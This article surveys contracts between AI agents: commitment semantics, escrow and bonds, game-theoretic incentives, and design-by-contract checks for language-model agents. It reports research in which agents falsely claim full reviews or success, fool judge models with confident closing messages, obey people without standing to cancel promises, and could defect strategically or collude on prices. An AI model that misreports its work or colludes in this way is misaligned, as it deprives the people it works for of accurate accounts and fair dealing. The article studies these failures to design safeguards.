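# Contracts Between AI Agents: Commitments, Enforcement and Liability

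## What a contract between AI agents is for

A contract between AI agents is an explicit record of commitments that two or more software agents accept for their principals (the people or companies they act for) and that a person, a court or another program can check or enforce. An agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for its principal. A commitment is a promise by one party to another to bring something about, often only if a stated condition holds. Some of these records are also legally valid contracts, while others are only data files that a payment service acts on. The idea is older than language models. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one program announced a task and others bid for it. Such contracts matter more in practice now that companies have begun to let agents buy, sell and delegate for them.

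### A job for 180 dollars

Sharma (2026) works through one such exchange in *PACT*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working document that an individual has submitted to the body behind many internet standards. It has no official standing. In the example, one company's agent hires another company's agent to transform a data set by 14 November 2026 for 180 USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. Suppose the data are two million customer records full of duplicates and badly formatted addresses, and the buyer wants them clean.

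Neither side can inspect how the other works. The buyer's agent receives messages and, eventually, a file, but it cannot see which model the seller runs, what instructions that model received or what it did with the rows. The seller's agent could clean the first fifty thousand records, copy the rest unchanged and report that the job is finished.

This can happen without any plan to cheat. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on twelve models file-review tasks, such as security audits and checks of mathematical proofs, and compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. The test was lenient, because reading a single line of a file counted as looking at it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because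 it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. Nobody had told the agents to cut corners, and they were not being paid.

A buyer might ask a second model to read the seller's transcript and judge the work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found this a weak safeguard in simulated customer service. Five judge models from 2024 and 2025, tested with several kinds of prompt, never scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. Independent checking looked more promising. Agents falsely reported success in 45 to 48% of their failures in airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer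 could check the result. Advani acknowledges that a single domain with such checking cannot show that it caused the difference.

The seller is also at risk, because once it sends the clean file, the buyer has both the file and the money and can avoid paying by claiming the work is poor.

### The parts of a contract

A contract deals with these worries by fixing the terms before work starts. The entries for the data job are based partly on Sharma's example, with added details where the example has gaps.

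| Part | What it settles | In the data job |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who owes what to whom | The two companies, each under an identifier tied to its signing key |
| Preconditions | What must be true before a party owes its performance | The buyer has supplied readable records and set the price aside |
| Guarantees | What a party promises will hold once the preconditions are true | Every record comes back clean by 14 November |
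| Invariants | What must hold at every moment while the contract runs | The records stay confidential |
| Verifier | Who or what decides whether a party has met a term | An outside auditor runs a test that both companies accepted |
| Remedy | What the injured party receives after a breach | The buyer recovers its payment and may have a claim on the seller's deposit |

An agent breaches a contract when the preconditions are met but it fails to do what the contract requires. If a usable file from the buyer is a precondition and the file arrives corrupted, the seller can return nothing without breaching the contract.

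The wording of a guarantee matters. If a seller promises only that 99% of the returned rows will be valid, it can keep that promise by returning one correct row out of millions. Sharma therefore also requires a condition on completeness.

Some work is also hard to check by any method. A program can test the format of an address, but whether a logo is compelling is a matter of taste. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that an agent should delegate a task only when someone can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise split the task until each piece can be checked. Much paid work may not split that neatly. For example, every citation in a research memo can pass a check while the memo reaches a silly conclusion. Tomašev and colleagues also want automatic penalties for breach, and terms that protect the seller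 as firmly as the buyer, such as compensation for a cancelled job. They accept that for short, low-stakes tasks, negotiating and checking can cost more than the work is worth.

Four devices recur in these schemes:

- **Escrow** is the buyer's payment in the hands of a third party, which passes it on only when the seller meets the agreed conditions.
- **A bond** is money the seller deposits in advance and loses, in whole or part, after a breach. In Sharma's example it is 18 USDC, a tenth of the price.
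- **A digital signature** is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. It ties the key's holder to a record, and leaves open whether the record is true.
- **A hash** is a short string that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file gives a different string. If both companies sign the hash of the acceptance test, the buyer cannot quietly swap in a harsher test later.

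### Why a promise is not enough

Game theorists model the underlying problem as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In the data job, the seller cooperates by cleaning every record and the buyer by paying in full. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the seller's first in each cell.

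| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Seller defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer cooperates, the seller gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the buyer defects, the seller gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The seller therefore gets one unit more by defecting, whatever it believes the buyer will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The buyer has the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. Current language models also defected throughout when Tewolde and colleagues gave them such games with no mechanism to support cooperation.

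Promises exchanged beforehand don't change the payoffs in any of the four cells, which is why economists call them cheap talk. An enforced penalty does change the payoffs. If a defector always loses 2 units, a player who defects against a cooperator ends with 1, less than the 2 from cooperating, and a player who defects against a defector ends with −1, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is then the dominant choice. Any certain penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because defection gains 1. If only half of all breaches are detected, the penalty has to exceed 2. The size of a useful bond therefore depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that someone notices a breach, proves it and rules on it in time.

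The model has both players move at once, but in most trades one side pays or works first and benefits later, which exposes it to the hold-up problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who pays a contractor for a house that will not be ready for over a year. In the data job, either company can be exposed. A buyer that pays up front may receive nothing. A seller that works first spends perhaps 100 dollars on computing, and then has a clean list of another firm's customers that it cannot sell elsewhere. The buyer can then offer 40 dollars, and the seller is better off accepting than refusing. A seller that foresees this declines the job, even though both companies would have gained from it at a price of 180 dollars.

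People rely on reputation and repeat business for much of what a contract provides. Wyse and colleagues doubt that agents can do the same, since anyone can start or shut down an agent at will and it may have no lasting reputation to lose. The agent's principal may well have one, which is a reason to tie the agent's signature to a company.

Escrow directly addresses the hold-up problem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a version that pays the seller as soon as its agent proves completion, without further approval from the buyer. The buyer therefore cannot withhold a payment that is due, and the seller cannot collect early. This protection depends on how well the contract defines "complete", because strict enforcement also enforces any mistakes in the agreement.

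### Reliable, credible, answerable

Arguments for agent contracts often conflate three aims. The first is to make an agent more reliable. The second is to make its promises credible to the other party, which usually cannot inspect the agent. The third is to ensure that an identifiable person or company has to account for a failure and pay for it.

A contract can easily serve one of these aims without serving the others. A small firm may run an excellent data-cleaning agent and find no buyers because it can't show strangers that the agent is good. A bond would help that firm without changing the agent. A careless seller with a large enough bond can credibly offer clean data or full compensation, but the buyer who needed the data on the 14th may still not have it. Signed logs may establish whose agent spoiled the records, but the company responsible may be bankrupt. The aims do support one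 another somewhat, since a company that stands to lose its bond has a reason to test its agent.

If Sharma is right, answerability is the least developed of them. By late 2026 an agent could prove its identity, show whose authority it acted under and pay for a service, but no specification in that family covered who owes whom when the work is wrong. Sharma is promoting a proposal, so the claim is worth checking against the standards now in use, chiefly A2A for messages between agents and the Agent Payments Protocol for purchases.

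### What changes at the boundary between organisations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of the risks. Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, prepared it for the Australian government, and the Australian AI Safety Institute released it in August 2026 as its first publication. The paper sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. A single organisation that runs every agent has authority over the whole system. When several organisations share a marketplace or an agreement, each controls only its own agents. On the open internet there may be no common rules, and the paper advises treating every counterparty there as a possible adversary.

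Some failures between agents involve no bad faith. For example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The order is correctly formatted, and neither agent sees a problem. A shared vocabulary makes this kind of misunderstanding less likely, and a dispute clause settles whose reading counts if one still occurs.

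An agent may also agree to a deal it no longer has the authority to make. Suppose a company allows its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked the limit only at the start, then closes a deal above the new limit. Within a single firm, somebody could cancel the order. But a separate supplier may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process at human speed. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents restate the terms before they commit, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period afterwards.

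Finding the cause of a failure is harder too. Each company logs its own agent's actions, and without a shared system of identities, nobody can combine the logs into a single record. Punishing the agent achieves nothing, because dismissal and liability do not deter software, so Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be accountable for every agent.

An agent may also behave strategically, by claiming to have finished a job that it did not finish, or by building up trust over many small trades and then defecting on a large one. The controls the survey lists for this include reputation records, human approval of large deals, and commitment devices, which let agents make enforceable promises.

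Most of these cases are constructed or come from simulations. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare, and Walmart's automated negotiators dealt with human suppliers. Contracts between two parties could also make some harms worse. Pricing agents can settle on high prices without being told to, so that every seller involved profits while customers pay more. An enforceable agreement between those agents would keep the prices high.

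Four questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a message format and a frozen deposit:

1. What does each party promise?
2. How does a breach come to light?
3. What makes the promise binding?
4. Who bears the loss?

In the data job, the seller promises clean records by 14 November and the buyer promises 180 dollars. An independent verifier tests the delivery before any money is released. Both companies are bound because they have already handed over the price and the bond. But under the contract the seller can lose at most 180 dollars, and only 18 of that is on deposit. If bad addresses send 50,000 dollars' worth of goods to the wrong places, the buyer bears nearly all of the loss unless a court decides otherwise.

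## Public promises in agent communication protocols

By 1980, computer scientists were writing contracts between programs for networks in which no program could gain by cheating. Over the next two decades, researchers worked out what a promise between programs must be when their owners have different interests.

### The Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, wanted a network of computers, or nodes, to share out work without a central scheduler. The main example is a simulated system that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, and others have processing power but no sensors. They find each other in four steps:

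1. Node 25 needs signal data, so it becomes the manager of that task and broadcasts an announcement. This gives the type of task and the manager's position, the conditions for bidding (a sensor, and a location in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Each eligible sensor node compares the announcements it has received and bids to the nearest manager just before the deadline. Node 42 sends its position and a list of three sensors.
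3. Node 25 chooses a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract for two of the three.
4. Node 42, now the contractor, sends interim reports if the manager wants partial results, and a final report when it finishes.

A contractor can become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the pieces. Ye and Tan have since extended this design for language-model agents.

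Smith's "contract" has no penalty for failure. Bids are binding in that a node cannot refuse an award and has to queue the jobs if it wins several at once. But if a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again, gives it to another node and absorbs the delay. The manager can also back out by sending a termination message that stops the job and all its subcontracts. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) point out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that it could do this to a half-finished job without compensating anyone. That was sensible in Smith's setting, where all the nodes were solving one problem together and wasted effort was no loss to the individual contractor, but a company that has spent 100 dollars on computing for a cancelled job loses that money.

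### Messages defined by the sender's beliefs

Smith specified which slots a message has and left most of their content to the user. Later projects tried to define what the messages mean. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of an American defence research programme in the late 1980s. Its designers treated every agent as if it had a store of facts, so an agent that sends "tell: it is raining" is reporting what is in its own store. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, based its language on a formal logic of belief and intention. It made its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA 2002) a standard in December 2002.

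In a sample exchange from FIPA (2000), one agent asks another to deliver a box to a certain location, and the second replies with "agree" and adds that the job has low priority. FIPA treats this reply as a report about the second agent's intentions, although it looks like a promise.

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that no outsider can check whether an agent believes what it reports. Suppose the seller's agent in the data job tells the buyer that every record is clean, when half of them are not. Under a belief-based definition, the agent has misused the message only if it did not believe what it sent. Checking this would require looking inside the program, which the seller will rarely allow. Even then, most programs contain nothing labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists of beliefs can behave differently because the rest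 of their code differs. Singh (1999) writes in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that beliefs and intentions "cannot be uniformly determined" in a system whose agents come from many developers. This standard cannot settle a dispute, because nobody can show that an agent has violated it.

The definitions also rule out some useful messages. In FIPA's language, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes the other doesn't already know it, as Singh (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*. After haggling, a buyer's agent might want to close the deal with "so the price is 180 dollars". The rule forbids this message because the seller already knows the price.

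### The social commitment

Singh proposed defining a message between agents by the obligation it publicly creates, just as a bidder who raises a hand at an auction owes the price whatever they were thinking. The basic unit is the social commitment, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. In the data job, the seller's commitment could be written C(seller, buyer, 180 dollars in escrow, clean file by 14 November).

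An earlier version, in Singh (1999), *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, also includes a context group, the community whose rules apply to the commitment. The group acts as a court of appeal. In the data job, it might be the marketplace where the two companies met. The paper lists six operations on a commitment and who may carry them out. Singh's later work adds detachment.

| Operation | Who may perform it | In the data job |
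|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The seller's agent offers to do the work for 180 dollars |
| Detach | Whoever makes the condition true | The buyer puts the money in escrow, so the seller now owes the file outright |
| Discharge | The debtor, by bringing about the result | The seller delivers a clean file on 12 November |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | The seller withdraws |
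| Release | The creditor or the context group | The buyer no longer needs the file and lets the seller off |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the context group | A subcontractor takes over the cleaning |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the context group | The buyer transfers its claim to a sister company |

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) treats a commitment as terminated if the debtor cancels it before its condition comes true, and as violated if the debtor cancels it afterwards. If the condition is that the buyer's money is in escrow, the seller can withdraw its offer freely until then. If the money never arrives, the commitment expires and neither side has done anything wrong.

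Under the 1999 rules, a debtor can delegate a commitment to a new debtor without the creditor's consent, so a buyer that chose a careful seller might end up with a careless subcontractor. Singh (2019) addresses this risk in a later edition of *Service-Oriented Computing* by keeping the original debtor ultimately responsible.

### Finding a breach in the message log

Because messages create and change commitments, a program can work out the state of each commitment from a log of the messages. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for programming agents around commitments, gives the example of a purchase. The seller's offer creates two commitments. The first is to ship the goods within five seconds of payment, provided the bank transfers at least the full price within five seconds of the offer. The second is to refund the payment within two seconds if the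 seller fails to ship in time. The short deadlines are only for demonstration. Here is one possible run, with figs at a price of 10.

| Second | Event | Commitment to ship | Commitment to refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The seller offers figs for 10 | Created | Created |
| 3 | The bank transfers 10 to the seller | Detached, due before second 8 | Not yet triggered |
| 8 | No shipment has appeared | Violated | Detached, due before second 10 |
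| 9 | The seller refunds 10 | Still violated | Discharged |

The log contains an offer and a timely payment but no shipment, so the seller is in breach, whether or not it meant to ship. The agreed remedy is a refund. If the bank had transferred the money at second 6, the commitment to ship would already have expired, and the commitment to refund would never have come into force because it depends on a violation. Under these terms, a buyer who pays late can lose both the figs and the money, even though the seller has broken no promise. Because the rule is public, anyone who reads it can find this gap in advance.

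The method also needs a log both sides accept, but Azorus has no central log. Each agent stores the messages it sent or received and stamps them with its own clock. If the bank sends the transfer just before the deadline and the seller receives it just after, the payment is on time in one log and late in the other. The buyer never receives the transfer message, so it needs the bank's records to prove it paid. Chopra and colleagues suggest adding shared records or using existing techniques that keep the agents' views consistent.

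Even a perfect log contains only messages. The message "Shipment: done" discharges the commitment whether the crate holds fresh figs, rotten figs or nothing. Singh wanted a commitment to depend on what happens in the world, but in practice a program receives only reports of the world, and current agents often report work they have not done. For the data job, the log would have to include the result of the auditor's test as well as the seller's message that the file is clean.

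### Paying to leave

Breaking a promise can produce more total gain than keeping it. Suppose the seller in the data job would make a profit of 80 dollars from the 180-dollar price, and the buyer would gain 40 dollars because the clean file is worth 220 dollars to it. Before the seller starts, another customer offers it a job that needs the same machines and would bring a profit of 200 dollars. If the seller switches, it gains that 200 dollars, and the two companies lose the combined 120 dollars they would have gained from the data job. Switching is efficient for any rival job that would bring the seller more than 120 dollars in profit.

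Sandholm and Lesser's levelled commitment contract lets a party leave at any time by paying the other a penalty agreed at the start. Suppose a seller would earn 80 dollars under the contract but is offered another job worth 200, and the buyer would lose 40 dollars if the seller left. With a penalty of 40 dollars, the seller takes the new job and keeps 160, and the buyer recovers its loss without filing a claim. With a penalty of 10 dollars, the seller would leave even for a job worth 100, gaining 10 while the buyer loses 30. With a penalty of 150 dollars, the seller would turn down the job worth 200. The ideal penalty equals the buyer's loss, but the buyer has a reason to exaggerate that loss.

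The option to leave can also make a deal possible where no fully binding contract would work. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a buyer expects an outside offer to do its task for between 0 and 100, and a seller expects an outside offer to pay it between 0 and 110, with every amount equally likely. If they wait for those offers, the buyer will pay 50 on average and the seller will receive 55, so no binding price suits both. If they instead agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the buyer leaves and 20 if the seller leaves, the buyer's expected cost falls to about 45.8 and the seller's expected income rises to about 61.7, because each can still accept an unusually good outside offer.

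These figures already account for strategic behaviour. In this version the seller decides first. If it considered only its own penalty, it would leave for any offer above 72.5. But there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will leave afterwards, which would free the seller and also bring it 30. The seller therefore leaves only for offers above about 87, and some exits that would have benefited the pair never happen.

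Because a party can leave for any reason by paying the penalty, nobody has to verify that its server really broke down, which a contract full of exceptions would require. Sandholm and Lesser assume that the penalty will be collected, but strangers on the internet would need a deposit or a court to ensure this.

### Who may release an agent from a promise

A debtor can also drop a commitment without penalty if the creditor releases the debtor from it. The debtor must know who the creditor is, and current language models are bad at acting on that knowledge. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested six models as assistants in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, somebody cancels. It may be Alice, a colleague she named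 to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot, and the message may be direct, a hint or a second-hand report. In some episodes, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.

Wei and colleagues use "standing" for the right to release a promise. Following Singh, they give it to the creditor, to anyone the creditor has named, and to anyone the operator's policy authorises. Seniority alone does not give a manager standing. They built 1,440 episodes and reported results on 1,080. They counted two errors: dropping a promise because someone without standing said to, and carrying out a promise after a valid release.

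Smaller models tended to perform actions that Alice had cancelled. After she cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B still performed the action in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged her message, then booked the room a few turns later when the agenda was ready. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague cancelled directly and in 97% when the manager did. For gpt-6.1-sol, the figures were 83% and 100%. Forgetting accounts for part of this, since the two models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled in 31% and 17% of runs, respectively. When a colleague revived a request that Alice had cancelled, five of the six models obeyed in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol obeyed in 8%.

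A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a promise raised the larger models' share of fully correct runs, from 35 to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50 to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol. The smaller models also got more runs fully right, with Gemma-4-12B rising from 36 to 59%, but they still often acted on released promises. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 62% of runs with the policy and 67% without it. Reminding a model whom it owed could make this error more common. When Wei and colleagues showed Gemma-4-12B a note saying it had an open commitment to Alice, and did not update the note after she cancelled, its rate of carrying out released promises rose from 53 to 74%.

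A ledger kept by the agent itself worked better. It listed each promise, its creditor and its current status, and the model received it again after every message.

| Model | Acts on a released promise | Same, with ledger | Fully correct, policy only | Fully correct, policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 35% | 40% |
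| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 63% | 73% |

The first two columns come from runs without the policy. Without it, the ledger also did harm, because the models recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42 to 85% of the relevant runs and then acted on them. In the last two columns, only gpt-6-luna's improvement is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

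Wei and colleagues conclude that standing, not rank, should decide who may release a promise. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because its scoring assumes it. The case for the rule comes from moral philosophy and Singh's account of commitments, but a company may write a policy that lets managers cancel their staff's requests. The experiment does show that models apply neither rule consistently. The chats were scripted, all the speakers worked for one company, and most runs had the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the smaller models tested acted on fewer released promises but gave in more often to people without standing.

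### Commitments for agents that chat

Agents in Azorus avoid these errors because they never have to interpret a sentence. A developer writes down the commitments and the permitted messages, and the software generates rules that compute which commitments are open, discharged or violated. The agent's plans then use the result. For example, once the commitment to ship is detached, the seller ships if the goods are in stock and sends a refund if they are not. A simpler program that ships whenever a payment arrives would ship even if the offer had already expired. Such mistakes are easy to make because the six message types in the purchase example can be sent and received in 658 different complete sequences.

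The evidence for Azorus is still limited. Chopra and colleagues argue for it with worked examples but do not measure whether developers using it make fewer mistakes. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) lists the software as an alpha version. Commitments also do not make either party act first. If the buyer waits for the goods and the seller waits for the money, the purchase never happens, and neither side is in breach.

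Language-model agents can put free text into their messages, including under current standards such as A2A, so they have to recognise when a sentence makes a promise or releases someone from one. Azorus uses fixed message types for this. Ordinary code can then track the promise exactly. A sensible design would have the model translate each message into an operation such as "release", and have code check that the sender is the recorded creditor before changing the promise's status. The ledger in Wei and colleagues' experiment only partly follows this design, because the model both interprets the message and writes the record.

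Checking who sent a release matters more between companies than in an office chat. If the seller's agent abandons the data job because a stranger in a shared channel wrote "don't bother", the seller is in breach and the buyer has no file. Code that accepts a release only with the buyer's digital signature would prevent this, but it would also ignore a real but casual release, such as a message from the buyer's agent that it probably won't need the file. The seller would then have to ask for a signed release or finish the job.

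## Design by contract applied to language-model agents

Smith and Singh wrote contracts for separate programs, but programmers have long divided duties in a similar way inside a single program. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, proposed that every routine should have a contract with the code that calls it, and named the method design by contract. Since 2025 several groups have adapted the method to language-model agents, but the evidence that it improves the agents' behavior is mixed.

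### Who is at fault when a check fails

The seller in the data job might use a short function like this:

```
remove_duplicates(rows)
    require   every row has a customer number
    ensure    every customer number in rows appears
              exactly once in the result
```

The "require" line is the precondition, which the caller must meet. The "ensure" line is the guarantee, which the supplier (whoever wrote the function) must meet. If a row arrives without a customer number, the caller is at fault and the guarantee no longer binds the supplier. If the rows meet the precondition but a number still appears twice in the result, the supplier is at fault. The function therefore doesn't have to handle missing numbers, and the caller doesn't have to check the result for duplicates. Both sides can ignore anything the contract leaves out, so when a customer has two addresses, this function can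 keep the old one without breaching the contract.

Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen extended the idea in 2002 to cases where one party hands the other a piece of working code. Suppose the buyer gives the seller a lookup function that should return the town for any valid postcode. The seller can't check beforehand that it will do so for every postcode. Findler and Felleisen wrap the function in a monitor that checks each call and stores both parties' names. If the seller's program sends "12" as a postcode, the monitor blames the seller. If the postcode is valid and the lookup returns a blank, the monitor blames the buyer, even though the error surfaces in the seller's program.

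In blame assignment, the error report identifies the party that broke its side of the contract, which may not be the party whose program crashed. This is a narrow, technical form of accountability. The finding is only as reliable as the contract, and it does not make the party at fault pay for the damage.

An ordinary function's code fixes its behaviour, so a developer can test or prove a guarantee once and callers can rely on it. A language model's replies vary from run to run and can change with the text it reads. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that a guarantee about a model's reply holds only where the surrounding program checks it. A contract for an agent needs checks that run while the agent works and a plan for when a check fails.

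### Agent Behavioral Contracts

The most elaborate version is in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, February 2026), which writes a contract as C = (P, I, G, R).

| Part | What it covers | A possible entry for the data job |
|---|---|---|
| P, preconditions | The situation before the agent starts | The file is readable |
| I, invariants | The agent's situation at every step | No customer's details appear in the agent's messages |
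| G, governance | Each action the agent takes | The agent spends no more than 100 dollars on computing |
| R, recovery | What happens after a violation | The software names the broken rule and asks the model to try again |

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, while an agent can violate a soft rule, such as one requiring a professional tone, without breaching the contract if it recovers soon enough.

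Almost nothing of Meyer's guarantee remains in this list. Bhardwaj defines an agent's postcondition as its invariants still holding when it stops, so a seller's agent that did nothing could comply. A rule such as "if the job is marked finished, the file passes the test" would help, although an agent that never marked the job finished would also satisfy it. The contract also has no second party, because an operator writes it for its own agent and nobody else can claim anything under it.

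#### Compliance as a probability

Since models vary, Bhardwaj asks how likely an agent is to comply. Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft rules that the agent meets at step t. Over a session of T steps that starts with the preconditions true, the agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if:

- **Hard rules:** P[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t ≤ T] ≥ p
- **Soft rules:** P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a step t′ from t to t + k with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p

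One of the paper's examples sets p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3. At least 99% of sessions must then be free of hard violations. If the contract has ten soft rules, then in at least 99% of sessions, an agent that breaks two or more of them at once must get back to breaking at most one within three steps.

This still lets the agent break the same soft rule at every step of every session, because one broken rule in ten is within the tolerance. The agent can also break two rules for three steps, comply for one step and then repeat the pattern. An operator who cares strongly about a rule should make it a hard rule.

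The case for recovery is that even rare violations accumulate over a long session. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 completes a 100-step session without a violation only 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If 95% of corrections succeed, and violations and failed corrections occur independently, the agent repairs every violation with probability at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. But it still commits one violation per session on average, and correction can't undo every kind of violation. The agent can replace a rude sentence, for example, but can't recall customer records it has already sent to a stranger.

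#### The drift bound

Bhardwaj also tries to limit drift, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its contract over a long session. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of broken rules with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from that of a well-behaved reference run. The model of drift is a standard equation from physics:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

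Here α is the rate at which drift builds up on its own, γ is how strongly enforcement reduces it, and the last term adds random noise of size σ. These two effects balance when α = γD, so drift settles on average at D* = α/γ.

If α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per step, drift grows by 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 per step at D = 0.05 and shrinks by 0.02 per step at D = 0.2. Drift settles around 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, and doubling γ would halve that to 0.05.

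D* is the score's average, and under the equation the score is above it half the time. With σ = 0.02, the chance that the score is above 0.2 is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, by the theorem. Requiring γ to exceed α adds very little, since it only ensures that the average is below 1, and the score can't go above 1 anyway.

The mathematics is standard, so the open question is whether agents' drift follows the equation. In sessions of 12 turns, the fitted curves explained between 49 and 75% of the variation in drift. GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, and the other models' scores also rose in the second half. The scores might have levelled off later, but the sessions were too short to tell. The experiment also could not show that contracts reduce drift, because drift is scored against a contract and the agents without one had no score.

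#### Chains of agents

Suppose one agent removes duplicates, another corrects addresses and a third exports the file. Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which the contracts of two neighbouring agents combine into a contract for the pair:

1. The earlier agent's output has a type that the later agent accepts.
2. The earlier agent's postcondition, together with a check at the handoff, ensures the later agent's precondition.
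3. The later agent's rules forbid nothing that the earlier agent's rules allow.
4. If the earlier agent has to recover from a violation, the result still meets the later agent's precondition.

Condition 4 is easy to overlook. In a loan-processing example, an agent recovers by asking the applicant for the data again, but the new data no longer fit what the next agent needs. Condition 3 seems too strict because it rules out a sensible arrangement in which the first agent may open the raw records but the exporting agent may not.

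If each of the three agents complies 95% of the time and they fail independently, the chain complies 0.95³ ≈ 85.7% of the time. Two handoffs that each work 98% of the time reduce this to 82.3%. Even with perfect handoffs, each agent would have to comply about 98.3% of the time for the chain to reach 95%.

Bhardwaj warns that the multiplication overestimates compliance when all the agents run on the same model and so share its weaknesses. In this calculation, it more likely underestimates compliance. If the three agents tend to fail on the same jobs, the chain complies more often, up to 95% of the time. In the worst case, their failures never coincide and the chain complies 85% of the time. Shared weaknesses do more damage when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

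### More violations with a contract than without

Bhardwaj tested the software in two ways. The first was a benchmark of 200 scenarios with no live agent. Each scenario is an invented record of five to eight steps in which the violations are already marked, for example by a field reading "personal data detected: true". The software found every violation. As the paper acknowledges, this shows only that the software applies its own rules consistently. The benchmark does not test whether anything could have detected the personal data.

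The second test consisted of 1,980 live sessions on ten financial-advice tasks. In the main experiment, seven models from six companies each ran 30 six-turn sessions with a contract and 30 without. In the sessions with a contract, the software added the rules to the model's prompt and requested a new reply after a soft violation. GPT-4o-mini judged each reply against the same 12 rules in both groups.

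The agents with contracts had 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session. The paper's abstract describes these as violations that agents without contracts "miss entirely", and its discussion compares a contract to a test suite, which reveals bugs that were already there.

The results do not support this comparison. Bhardwaj ran the evaluator over the sessions without contracts too and found only 0.00 to 0.30 soft violations per session. If agents had been committing the same violations without contracts, the evaluator should have found them. Average soft compliance was 83% with a contract and 98% without. Either the contract made the agents break more soft rules, or the evaluation treated the two groups differently. GPT-5.2 had 6.07 violations in six turns, with hardly any variation between sessions, as would be expected if a single rule counted as broken on nearly every turn.

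The evidence for hard rules is somewhat better. Compliance rose from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, with no significant change for the other five models. But the software only logged hard violations and never asked for a new reply after one, so the improvement probably came from telling the models the rules in the prompt.

The evidence on recovery is hard to interpret. When Bhardwaj switched recovery off, GPT-5.2 had the same soft compliance, 83.1%, and the same 6.07 violations. Its overall reliability index fell from 0.949 to 0.741, but recovery is part of that index. For each of four models, average drift was also identical to three decimals across five versions of the contract, including one with no rules. The paper says each version was run in its own sessions, and models that vary from run to run should not produce such exact matches.

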